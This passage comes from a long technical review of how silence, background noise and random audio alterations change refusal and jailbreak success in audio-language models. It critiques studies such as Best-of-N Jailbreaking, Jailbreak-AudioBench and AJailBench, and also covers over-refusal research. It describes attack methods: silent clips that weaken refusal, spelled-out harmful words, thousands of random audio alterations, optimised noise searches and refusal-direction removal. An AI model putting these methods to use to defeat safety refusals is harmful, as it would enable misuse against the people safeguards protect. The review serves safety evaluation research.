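| Model and benchmark | No remedy | Added sentence | Self-consistency |
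|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 10.2% | 10.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC | 9.0% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, GSM8K | 13.0% | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, ARC | 15.7% | 11.0% | 10.8% |

The added sentence did not consistently help, and in later tests a similar instruction made accuracy worse. When Sun and colleagues played unrelated speech, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.3% to 60.6% with a mitigation prompt and from 67.4% to 66.0% without one. Mentioning the audio may have drawn more of the model's processing to it.

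Self-consistency, which takes a vote over eight answers, removed many of the changes, as averaging should if they were mostly random, but it did not remove the systematic harm. On ARC, noise lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy by 4.4 points without the vote and by 6.3 points with it, although the vote raised accuracy both with and without noise. In tests by Sun and colleagues, generating eight answers took seven to nine times as long as generating one.

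### Harmful written questions

Tests with arithmetic questions show that irrelevant audio can change a model's answers, but they don't measure its effect on refusal. In an early test of refusal, Yang, Qu and colleagues (*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, 2024) gave Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and two sizes of SALMONN 350 harmful written questions on subjects such as fraud, malware and illegal drugs. They presented the questions with and without audio clips lasting 2 to 14 seconds.

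Some clips were silent. Others contained Gaussian noise with the same average power as recordings of the questions read aloud. A third set contained much louder Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation equal to digital full scale. At that level almost a third of the samples exceed full scale, so the model's software may have clipped or rescaled them.

Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 1.0, and another model, Llama Guard 3, judged the replies. The main measure was the attack success rate per question, which counted an attack as successful if any of the five replies was harmful. The researchers repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results.

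Qwen-Audio's rate was 19.7% without audio. Adding audio changed it by up to 32.58 percentage points, which must have been an increase, to about 52%, because the rate could not fall that far. This was the largest change among 21 combinations of clip type and length.

Both conditions used a temperature of 1.0, which makes individual replies unpredictable, and allowed five attempts at each question, which raises the rate per question (Qwen-Audio's rate per attempt without audio was only 7.5%). With 350 questions and three repetitions, random sampling would typically move the difference between two conditions by about 2 points at most. Chance cannot explain a difference of 32.58 points, even though it is the largest of 21 results.

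Mishearing cannot explain the increase in harmful replies either. Qwen-Audio normally had to read the question and answer it to give a harmful reply, so audio that merely distracted the model should have made such replies rarer. The audio therefore seems to have weakened the model's tendency to refuse, although the result does not show whether this required sound or would have happened with any extra input.

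Both silence and noise also affected Qwen2-Audio. Silence had little effect on the SALMONN models, but their rates with noise were high at every length. These two models are poor tests of refusal because they are built on Vicuna, a language model that Yang and colleagues describe as not safety-aligned. They also gave many irrelevant replies, which the judge counted as safe.

### The same questions spoken aloud

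Yang and colleagues also compared written and spoken versions of the questions without added noise. The spoken questions came with a written instruction to "generate detailed steps for the question in the audio". They also tested written questions with nearly the same instruction, to separate the effect of speech from that of the instruction. The table gives attack success rates per question.

| Model | Written question | Written, with instruction | Spoken, with instruction |
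|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The instruction to give detailed steps, on its own, raised Qwen-Audio's rate by 24 points, almost as much as the largest increase from silence or noise. Unlike silence or noise, the instruction is relevant to the request, but the similar increase shows how easily this model's refusals could be weakened. Its underlying language model, Qwen-7B-Chat, had a rate of only 8.1% on the plain written questions, so training on audio had probably already weakened the refusals.

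Speech raised the rates of both Qwen models by about 30 points compared with the same instruction in writing. For Qwen2-Audio, the instruction contributed importantly to this increase. Its rate was 25.4% for spoken questions with no written text, close to the 21.0% for plain written questions.

Gemini 1.5 Pro withstood direct questions but not a disguised version. A synthetic voice spelled out the harmful word letter by letter, and a written prompt told the model to assemble the word and answer the question. This produced at least one harmful reply for 70.7% of 50 questions, compared with 27.3% when the letters were in the written prompt instead. The attack used no noise and required the model to understand the letters.

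### What the internal representations show

To look for an explanation, Yang and colleagues averaged the vectors in each model's last layer for each harmful question. They then plotted the averages with t-SNE, a method that shows vectors with thousands of numbers as points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together.

On the maps, questions with audio clustered apart from those without it. In the Qwen models, each clip length shifted the points abruptly to a new place, while in SALMONN-7B, longer silence moved them gradually in one direction. The researchers suggest that audio moves a question into a region where the model's safety training has unpredictable effects.

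A t-SNE map can show that two groups of vectors differ, but not by how much, because the method does not preserve the distances between clusters and the layout can change with its settings and random starting point. Averaging the vectors can also move a point even if the model ignored the clip when choosing its reply. If a question has 20 tokens and a clip adds 80 vectors, the clip supplies four fifths of the average. The maps also include harmless questions only without audio, so they cannot show whether the models still separated harmful from harmless questions when a clip was present.

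Even a clear separation between activations would not prove that a model uses it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured refusal by comparing the scores of opening words such as "Sorry" with those of words such as "Sure". In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable, but removing the direction that separated them lowered the refusal score by only 0.10. Removing the corresponding direction in layer 16 lowered it by 7.10. The drop was only 1.79 when they derived the layer 16 direction using more naturally worded harmless requests.

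Internal measures can also stay nearly the same when behaviour changes. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the image vectors in 13 vision-language models with random noise. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points, but four standard measures of similarity between image and text vectors barely changed.

A better test of Yang and colleagues' explanation would be to measure how silence shifts the vector from which the model predicts its first word, then reverse that shift. If the refusals returned, the shift would be a likely cause of their disappearance.

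### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026, pairing harmful written questions with silence or noise. The original results may not carry over, because Qwen-Audio was easy to attack. A follow-up paper, *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), describes Qwen-Audio as lacking basic safety training for harmful queries, Qwen2-Audio as moderately safe and Qwen2.5-Omni as competitive.

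The most similar later experiment, in *SEA* (2025), used the two older Qwen models but split each harmful request between written text and a spoken key phrase. Adding noise to the audio raised the attack success rate from 24.1% to 34.3% for Qwen2-Audio and from 47.1% to 58.6% for Qwen-Audio. The noise may have weakened the models' tendency to refuse, but it could also have hidden the spoken phrase from whatever part of the model recognises harmful content. This design therefore cannot rule out mishearing, unlike one in which the whole question is written.

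If irrelevant audio mostly tips close decisions, as the near-ties that Sun and colleagues found suggest, a replication might show that it changes borderline refusals but not firm ones. In quiet recordings, Foo and Lee found an average refusal score for harmful requests of 6.9 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 13.1 in Ultravox and 3.0 in Audio Flamingo 3. Audio Flamingo 3 would then be the most likely of the three to change its refusals when someone adds a silent clip, though an average can hide many individual requests with scores near zero.

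## Refusal of spoken requests in ordinary noise

Noise over a harmful spoken request can hide the harmful words, and it may also change how likely the model is to refuse a request it understands. Most published tests report only how often the model gave a harmful answer, which doesn't separate the two effects.

### Possible replies to a harmful request

Suppose someone standing in traffic asks an assistant, "How do I steal a car?" The table lists the main kinds of reply.

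| Outcome | Example | What it suggests about hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with stealing a car." | The model heard the request |
| Harmful compliance | Steps for starting a car without its key | The model heard the important words |
| Harmless reply to the actual request | An explanation of the penalties for car theft | The model heard the request |
| Answer to a misheard question | Advice on sealing a car against rain | The model heard "seal" instead of "steal" |
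| Request to repeat | "Sorry, could you say that again?" | The model missed something |

A judge model with only two labels would label four of these five replies safe. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show which request the model refused, because the model may have heard the request as "How do I steal a card?" A search for stock refusal phrases may also count "Sorry, I can't make out what you said" as a refusal.

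### Compliance depends on understanding

A model's attack success rate (here, the share of harmful requests that end in harmful compliance) is zero if it understands and refuses every request, but also if noise prevents it from understanding any of them. A drop in the rate under noise can therefore reflect poorer comprehension rather than greater safety.

If a misheard request never leads to harmful compliance, the rate is the product of two probabilities:

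P(harmful compliance) = P(understood) × P(complied given understood)

For example, suppose an evaluator plays 100 harmful requests to a model in quiet. The model understands 98 and complies with 5. In noise, it understands only 50 but still complies with 5.

In quiet: 98/100 × 5/98 = 5%

In noise: 50/100 × 5/50 = 5%

The headline rate stays at 5%, but compliance with the requests the model understood rises from 5.1% to 10%. If that compliance had stayed at 5.1%, the headline rate would have fallen to about 2.6%, and the developer might have reported that the model was safer in noise.

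The assumption that a model never complies with a misheard request doesn't always hold. A model that hears "How do I steal a cart?" might still give advice that works for a car. An exact formula would add a second term, P(misunderstood) × P(complied given misunderstood). Evaluators can keep this term small by counting a request as understood if the model recognized its harmful purpose, even if it missed a word.

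### Comparing each request with itself

The rise from 5.1% to 10% does not by itself prove that noise made the model more compliant, because the 50 requests it understood in noise may differ from the others. Long requests, for instance, contain more clues and are easier to follow in noise. If all five requests that the model complied with in quiet were among these 50, it already complied with 10% of them without noise, and noise did not raise the rate.

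A paired comparison avoids this problem. The evaluator keeps only the requests that the model understood in both quiet and noise, and compares the model's two responses to each one. Suppose the model also understood all 50 requests in quiet. If it complied with one request in both conditions, one only in quiet and four only in noise, its compliance rose from 2 requests to 5.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If noise had no effect, each of the five changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the change in compliance is:

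(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Here n is the number of requests, b is the number the model complied with only in noise, and c is the number it complied with only in quiet. With n = 50, b = 4 and c = 1, compliance was 6 percentage points higher in noise, but the interval runs from −2.6 to 14.6. With ten times as many requests and the same proportions, the interval would run from 3.3 to 8.7 points, which would be good evidence of an increase. Playing the quiet recordings twice would show how many outcomes change without any noise.

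### Asking what the model perceived

These calculations require knowing which requests the model understood, and a refusal often doesn't show that. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) converted 972 harmful requests into 24 combinations of text, images, video and speech. They tested understanding separately by asking each model a harmless question, which was to describe what it perceived. Five language models compared the description with the original text and decided by majority vote whether the tested model had understood.

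The same five judges labelled the model's reply to the harmful request itself. Pan and colleagues used these labels to calculate a conditional attack success rate (the share of understood inputs that drew a harmful reply) and a conditional refusal rate. For inputs in a single medium, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful replies to 5.9% of the inputs it understood and refused 71.8%. At least 22% of its replies to these inputs were therefore neither harmful nor refusals, so refusals can fall without an equal rise in harmful replies.

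Seven of the 24 combinations include noisy speech. A speech recogniser initially transcribed 95.2% of the noisy clips exactly, and the researchers adjusted the noise until the recogniser transcribed every clip exactly. This makes mishearing less likely, but limits the test to noise that doesn't cause recogniser errors. The main results average noisy and clean speech together, so they don't isolate the effect of noise.

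The harmless question can also mismeasure understanding, because a model might refuse to describe a harmful recording and the judges could take the refusal for a failure to understand. That would exclude some of the requests the model is most likely to refuse. Still, such a check is the only way to calculate compliance given understanding, and neither of the next two sources reports one for speech in noise.

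### OpenAI's anecdotal evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o's safeguards were less robust with poor-quality audio, background noise or echoes. The evidence came from internal testing and from more than 100 outside testers. In the final phase, 65 of the outside testers used the phone app's voice mode, and some may well have spoken in noisy rooms. The card gives no rates or noise levels, so it's unclear how large or common the effect was.

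The GPT-4o system card gives figures for clean speech. OpenAI converted written safety tests to synthetic speech and scored transcripts of GPT-4o's spoken replies. On avoiding unsafe replies, the model scored 0.95 with text and 0.93 with audio. On avoiding over-refusal, it scored 0.81 with text and 0.82 with audio, so switching from text to clean speech made little difference on either measure. OpenAI warns that synthetic speech may not capture background noise or people talking over one another.

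OpenAI deployed GPT-4o with a second safeguard, a moderation model that read transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o said and blocked certain content. If noise led to a faulty transcript of a harmful request, the moderation model could miss the request even though GPT-4o had understood it. The product would then seem less safe, although GPT-4o's comprehension and tendency to refuse had not changed. The moderation model might still catch the harmful answer, because GPT-4o's own speech contains no street noise.

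The testers saw similar weakening when someone interrupted GPT-4o, deliberately or by accident. Interruptions could matter more for newer voice models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that listen and respond continuously, without waiting for a turn to end, so they could pick up a passing conversation while replying.

### Noise conditions in Jailbreak-AudioBench

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give separate results for crowd noise, machine noise and white noise. They converted 4,700 harmful questions, 2,497 explicit and 2,203 implicit, to synthetic speech. They then altered each recording in 20 ways, including by adding each kind of noise. The models answered each recording once. An attack counted as successful if the reply was longer than 50 words and Llama Guard 3 judged it harmful.

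The noise was probably 30 dB quieter than the speech, which is mild. The researchers give the signal-to-noise ratio as −30 dB, but that would make the noise a thousand times as powerful as the speech. A model couldn't answer specific questions through that much noise, yet noise hardly changed the attack success rate of one model, BLSP.

The table shows attack success rates for the explicit questions, with the changes in percentage points.

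| Model | No noise | Crowd | Machine | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +16.1 | +20.3 | +7.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +27.6 | +28.6 | +22.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18.2% | +1.9 | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −7.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −6.5 | −5.5 | −0.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | −1.6 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +4.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
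| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With about 2,500 questions, changes of up to two or three points could be due to chance for most of these models. GPT-4o-Audio was tested on only 262 of the explicit questions because of the cost, and it gave two more harmful replies in crowd noise. Its largest increase was 1.7 points, or four of 237 questions, with machine noise and implicit questions. Even if every reply that changed became harmful, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

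The increases for the two SALMONN models are far too large to be due to chance, and mishearing can't explain them, because noise doesn't help a model hear. But the models may not have become less likely to refuse. Their language model, Vicuna, has little safety training, so refusals may not have been the main reason two thirds of their replies to clean speech didn't count as successful attacks. Many of those replies may have failed because they were irrelevant or shorter than 50 words, and noise may have made the replies longer. SALMONN-13B's attack success rate also rose sharply after alterations that added no noise. It rose by 16 to 21 points when the researchers made part of the speech louder and by 24 points when they raised the pitch by eight semitones.

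Qwen2-Audio gave fewer harmful replies in all three kinds of noise, and Cheng and colleagues describe it as highly robust. Their measure doesn't show whether the model understood the questions. Worse understanding alone would explain the result in crowd noise only if understanding fell by 46%, which is implausible for noise this mild. The model may also have refused more often, given shorter replies or commented on the crowd instead of answering. Counting each outcome would show which happened.

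The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate almost as much as some kinds of noise do. For VITA-1.5, Llama Guard 3 classified 9 of 262 attacks using clean recordings as successful, while three volunteers who read the same replies counted 14, 17 and 19. Using the highest count would raise VITA-1.5's rate by almost four percentage points, nearly as much as crowd noise did. The volunteers judged only replies to unaltered recordings, so it isn't known whether their counts would differ as much from Llama Guard 3's for noisy ones.

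Cheng and colleagues also mapped the internal activations of three models. In all three, the audio encoder's output clustered by type of alteration, not by meaning. In Qwen2-Audio, the altered recordings moved close to the originals in later layers, while in SALMONN-7B they stayed apart. The researchers think this explains why SALMONN-7B is more vulnerable. But crowd noise changed Qwen2-Audio's rate by 7.7 points, four times as much as it changed MiniCPM-o's, even though the maps of Qwen2-Audio suggest that noise would barely affect it.

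### The refusal direction

If noise changes refusals of requests that a model understood, the change could arise in the audio encoder, the adapter or the language model. Foo and Lee used clean synthetic speech to study which of these parts refusal depends on. In each layer they tested, they found the direction from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. They removed that direction from the activations, much as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did with Whisper, and rescaled the activations to their original length. They measured how much this lowered the refusal score, which compares opening words that refuse with opening words that comply.

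In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction where audio enters the language model lowered the score by 0.013, which chance could explain. Removing 16 directions there lowered it by 0.14. The largest effect was in layer 17 of the language model's 28, where removing a single direction lowered the score by 9.19, more than the score's average of 6.85 for harmful requests. Layers 14 to 26 all had substantial effects. In the other four models, built on language models from three families, removal also had a much larger effect inside the language model than where audio enters it.

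Refusal of spoken requests also seems to rely largely on what the language model uses to refuse typed ones. Foo and Lee found the direction from typed requests and removed it while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech. The effect was 99% as large as when they removed the direction found from speech. But they say that their method shows where the score depends on a direction, not where the model computes refusal, and that more complicated patterns in the audio components could also contribute.

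A change in the score doesn't always change the reply. Removing the direction turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, but only 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5, which receives a transcript along with the audio. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher scores, which may have left them further from complying.

Foo and Lee did not test noise, so their results cannot show whether it weakens refusal. But a paired test using their score could be more sensitive than one that counts refusals, because the score can shift slightly even when the reply stays the same. With 238 requests, they estimated that removing the layer 16 direction changed the score by between −7.28 and −6.93. A test in noise would still have to exclude misheard requests, because loud noise could lower the score by keeping the harmful words from reaching the language model. The score fell by 4.7 when they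 replaced the audio encoder's output with zeros, which left the language model with no information about the speech.

### Background sound that makes a request harmless

Background sound can also show what a speaker means. If someone asks "How do I smash this car window?" while a child is crying inside the car, they are probably attempting a rescue. A model that ignores the crying may treat the question as a thief's and refuse, which would be an over-refusal.

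In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested 12 audio-language models on spoken sentences that sound harmful alone but harmless with their background noise. They took the sound from 50 AI-generated videos of scenes such as emergencies, sports and cooking, and paired each with ten sentences. They then varied the voice, emotion and speed of these 500 recordings to bring the total to 3,000. People who checked a tenth of the collection judged 92.0% of the sentences harmful in isolation and 95.3% harmless with the background.

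Annotators rated the speech 4.87 out of 5 for intelligibility, and Whisper transcribed it with a word error rate of 2.64% before the researchers added the background noise. These checks make widespread mishearing unlikely, but they don't show how accurately each of the 12 models recognized the words.

Every model refused some of the harmless requests, from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Yang and colleagues also played the sentences without background, where refusal is the right response. They combined the two results into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones not refused. The table's refusal rates for speech alone are calculated from that score and the over-refusal rate.

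| Model | Refused, speech alone | Refused, speech with background |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-Audio | 41.6% | 42.8% |

Overall, GPT-Audio refused about as often with the background as without it. When the researchers added a written description of the scene, the average over-refusal rate fell for every model, so the models had apparently failed to recognise the background or to connect it with the request.

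Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio may have had the best combined scores because they understood the scenes, or because background sound of any kind made them refuse less. Playing the same sentences over unrelated sounds, such as rain, would help distinguish these explanations. If the models had understood the original scenes, they should start refusing again. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Qwen2-Audio gave fewer harmful replies in noise. If it also refuses less in noise, it may often be responding to the background or to something it misheard. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different recordings and sounds.

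Removing the noise from requests like these also removes the evidence that they are harmless. Software that perfectly isolated the voice would turn each recording into its speech-alone version, and Kimi-Audio's refusals of these harmless requests would rise from 30.0% to 90.4%. A cascade has the same problem if its transcript contains only the spoken words. However, a model that relies on background sound is easier to deceive, because a thief could play a recording of a crying child to make a request seem harmless.

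Yang and colleagues tried prompting models to analyse the background and the speaker's intent before answering. Over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio and from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's starting rate is well below the 43.8% in the main results, so part of the apparent gain may depend on which recordings or run the comparison used. The figures cover only harmless requests, and the researchers caution that the prompt may not preserve refusals of harmful ones.

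They also shifted the activations of three open models away from refusal. This reduced over-refusal somewhat, but the models also refused fewer harmful requests, and their combined scores fell. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared defences against spoken attacks and found a similar conflict, in which greater robustness made models less useful on harmless requests.

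## Repeated random alterations as an attack

Cheng and colleagues played each noisy recording to each model only once. An attacker can try hundreds of random alterations of the same request and keep any that gets a harmful answer. Each alteration may sound harmless, and most will fail, but the attacker ends up with noise selected for its effect on the model.

### How small chances add up

If each attempt has the same chance p of ending in harmful compliance, and the attempts are independent, then:

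P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful reply on each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful reply in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. An evaluator who compares the worst of three noisy recordings with a single clean one could therefore find almost three times as many harmful replies in noise, even if noise has no effect.

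Attempts are not independent if a model always gives the same reply to the same audio, because repeating the audio cannot change the result. The formula also fails when an evaluator applies an average rate to a mixed set of requests. Suppose 10 of 100 harmful requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other 90 never succeed. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, for which the formula gives 63 successful requests after 100 attempts at each, but only the 10 vulnerable requests will succeed. Within this set, each failure makes it more likely that the request is one of the 90, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed.

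It is hard to prove that a request can never succeed. If 7,200 independent attempts all fail, each attempt's chance of success could still be as high as 0.04%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how often random alterations produce jailbreaks. For the audio part of the study, people read aloud 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. Each attempt combined random changes in speed, pitch and volume with background speech, noise and music. The researchers allowed up to 7,200 attempts per request and stopped when one succeeded. The table shows the share of requests with at least one success.

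| Model | Requests broken within 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 71% |
| DiVA | 87% |

DiVA is an open model built on Llama 3 8B, and the other three were commercial. All four were available in late 2024, so the results don't show how current models would do. The researchers switched off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models.

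Repeated attempts also give the judge model more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will raise about seven false alarms in 7,200 attempts, enough to make the attack appear to succeed on almost any request. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every reply that their judge had flagged. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. Some false alarms had already stopped further attempts on a request, so the final success rates may be slightly too low.

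Mishearing can't explain these successes, but some of the failed attempts may have failed because the altered recording was unintelligible.

### How success grew with the number of attempts

The success rate kept rising, but much more slowly than it would have if every request had the same chance. Hughes and colleagues described the growth with a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model. If b were 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. A rate of 25% would rise to 50%, and then to 71% after another tenfold increase. The researchers predicted the audio results at 7,200 attempts using only the first 1,000, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

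The success rate grows slowly with more attempts because requests differ greatly in difficulty and the easy ones succeed early. Across the study's runs, which also covered text and images, roughly as many requests first succeeded between 100 and 1,000 attempts as between 10 and 100. Requests that were hard for one Gemini model tended to be hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.58 when people read the requests aloud.

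Forecasts depend on what the forecaster assumes about requests that have not yet succeeded. Hughes and colleagues first assumed these requests would never succeed, which made the forecasts too low for several models. They then assumed each request had a small chance of succeeding. This improved some forecasts, but the forecast for one model's image results was 32 points too high.

### Chance and sensitivity to small changes

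A single alteration that disabled refusal across many requests would be more useful to an attacker than thousands of random attempts. Hughes and colleagues looked for one by applying the same 480 random alterations to every request. No alteration got past refusal on more than 4% of requests for either Gemini model.

Chance alone could produce this result. In what appears to be part of the same data, 902 of 76,320 attempts succeeded (1.2%), so the average alteration worked on about two requests. If all 480 alterations were equally effective, the most successful would still probably work on about seven of the 159 requests (4.4%) by chance, or slightly fewer if the requests differed in difficulty. The best actual alteration worked on no more than that.

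Searching more deliberately for effective alterations helped little. The researchers' best hand-built combination worked on 5% of requests to Gemini Flash and 8% of requests to Gemini Pro. An automated search improved success on the requests used for tuning but not on new ones. The researchers also found no link between a request's topic and the alterations that worked on it.

Many successes were partly luck. When the researchers played each successful recording to Gemini Flash another 200 times, it gave a harmful reply 15% of the time on average, with a median of about 2%. The audio was identical each time, so the variation came mainly from randomness in how the model generates text.

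Small changes to the audio also made successful alterations less effective. The software that changed the speed didn't produce exactly the same file twice, so reapplying a successful alteration gave a recording that sounded identical but had slightly different sample values. This lowered the average success rate from 14.6% to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" reduced it to 2.5%, and speeding up the speech by 10% before the alteration cut it to about a tenth. The chance of compliance therefore seems to vary sharply between recordings that are almost the same. If the successful recordings shared a sound that caused the model to comply, such small changes should have made less difference.

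### Repeating the unaltered audio

Hughes and colleagues also played the unaltered recordings 500 times each. The success rate with 500 altered attempts was 3 times as high as with this repetition alone for GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as high for Gemini Pro.

Variety between attempts seems to explain much of the rest. Success rose much more slowly when every attempt used the same alteration than when each used a new one. Random word choice also contributed, since success fell when the model had to choose its most probable words, and it fell more for audio than for text or images.

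But a higher success rate after 500 attempts doesn't prove that a typical alteration makes a model less likely to refuse. Alterations can help an attacker by giving more requests a small chance of success, even if they reduce the total number of harmful replies. In the example above, 10 requests are vulnerable and 90 never succeed, so 500 attempts without alterations would break 10 requests. If random alterations gave all 100 requests a 0.5% chance per attempt, the average chance would fall from 1% to 0.5%, but 500 attempts would break about 92 requests.

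### Whether background noise was responsible

The main experiment does not isolate the effect of background noise, because each attempt also changed the speed, pitch and volume and added speech and music. The paper gives two opposite descriptions of the signal-to-noise scale, so it is unclear how loud the noise was.

Hughes and colleagues tested alterations one at a time, using a synthetic voice. No alteration raised the success rate for direct requests by more than about 5 percentage points on any model. Even this figure may be too high, because it is the largest of many results. Background noise worked best when it was quieter than the request, while background speech rarely helped. Success fell almost to zero when the researchers more than tripled the speed, probably because the models could no longer understand the words.

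They also tried to predict which attempts would succeed from the strength of all six alterations and a description of the original recording. The predictions had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the description raised this to 0.68, so the alterations predicted success, but only weakly. Measuring the contribution of noise would require an experiment with thousands of attempts that varied only the noise.

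### AJailBench

In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to find effective alterations that preserve a request's meaning. Their benchmark, AJailBench, contains 1,495 harmful prompts converted to synthetic speech in 118 voices. The prompts were already written as jailbreaks, and the researchers kept only those that had worked on versions of ChatGPT, so high success rates are to be expected even without alterations.

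The search could combine seven kinds of alteration, including changes of speed, pitch and volume, tones outside the range of human hearing, and natural noise such as rain, crying and car horns. The aim was to make a model's replies as unlike standard refusals as possible. It used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, so its results are closer to computed noise than to Best-of-N's independent draws.

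The table compares clean recordings with those found by the search. Song and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. GPT-4o separately judged whether each reply violated a safety policy and rated its relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5.

| Model | No refusal phrase, clean → search | Policy violation, clean → search | Relevance, clean → search |
|---|---|---|---|
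| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% | 1.78 → 1.66 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% | 3.14 → 2.73 |
| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% | 2.74 → 2.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% | 3.27 → 2.88 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% | 2.80 → 2.63 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the alterations make the models less safe. All five models used fewer refusal phrases, but their replies also violated the policy less often and were less relevant. Mishearing could produce the same pattern. The evidence is mixed, however, because a separate harmfulness score rose for four of the models, with the largest rise for Gemini, from 3.08 to 3.43 out of 5.

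The starting rates are also uncertain. Another table in the paper lists success rates on the clean prompts of 13.7% instead of 35.6% for SALMONN, and 75.2% instead of 58.0% for DiVA. The two tables may use different prompts or runs. For SALMONN, DiVA and Qwen2-Audio, the difference between the tables is larger than the effect of the search.

The researchers tried to rule out mishearing by limiting how far an alteration could change the meaning. They explain how they set the limit in the preprint of the same paper (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Three students rated 150 altered clips for intelligibility, and the researchers found the amount of alteration at which most clips became hard to understand. They altered the whole benchmark by that amount, transcribed it with Whisper and compared the transcripts with those of the clean recordings. They used the average similarity, 0.638, as the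 minimum that the search would accept.

This is a lenient limit, because it comes from recordings that people struggled to understand. The search used fewer rounds of alteration than the limit, and the researchers checked that people could understand the final recordings. But neither step shows that the tested models understood them. The results also don't isolate the effect of natural noise. The search most often chose fades and changes of speed, which Song and colleagues report also had the strongest effect.

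### A baseline with equally many attempts

A success rate from repeated attempts means little without the number of attempts and the success rate for clean audio over the same number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues also tried choosing among altered versions based on the models' replies, on a small set of questions. The success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6% to 85.1% for SALMONN-7B and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio.

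Repetition alone could produce increases of this size. If every question had the same chance of success on each independent attempt, about five attempts with the clean recording would be enough for Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN-7B, and about 13 for GPT-4o-Audio. Questions differ in difficulty, so more attempts would probably be needed, and repetition would have no effect if the model always gave the same reply. Only a test that repeats the clean recordings can show how much of the increase came from the alterations.

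A fair comparison gives clean and altered recordings the same number of attempts, sampling temperature, judge and stopping rule. Reporting success per attempt as well as per request would show whether the alterations made harmful replies more common or spread them over more requests. AJailBench's published results are averages over five runs, which reduces the effect of luck, but they are not comparable with the best result of a search.

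Two further tests would help identify the effect of noise. In one, the evaluator would add a different random noise to the same speech on each attempt, and in the other, replay a single noisy recording equally often. If varied noise got the model to comply with more requests than the repeated recording did, the model would be sensitive to differences between noises. If both succeeded on about as many requests as clean audio, the successes would come from repetition, and there would be no evidence that noise had weakened refusal.

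## Noise computed to change a model's behaviour, and random noise as a defence

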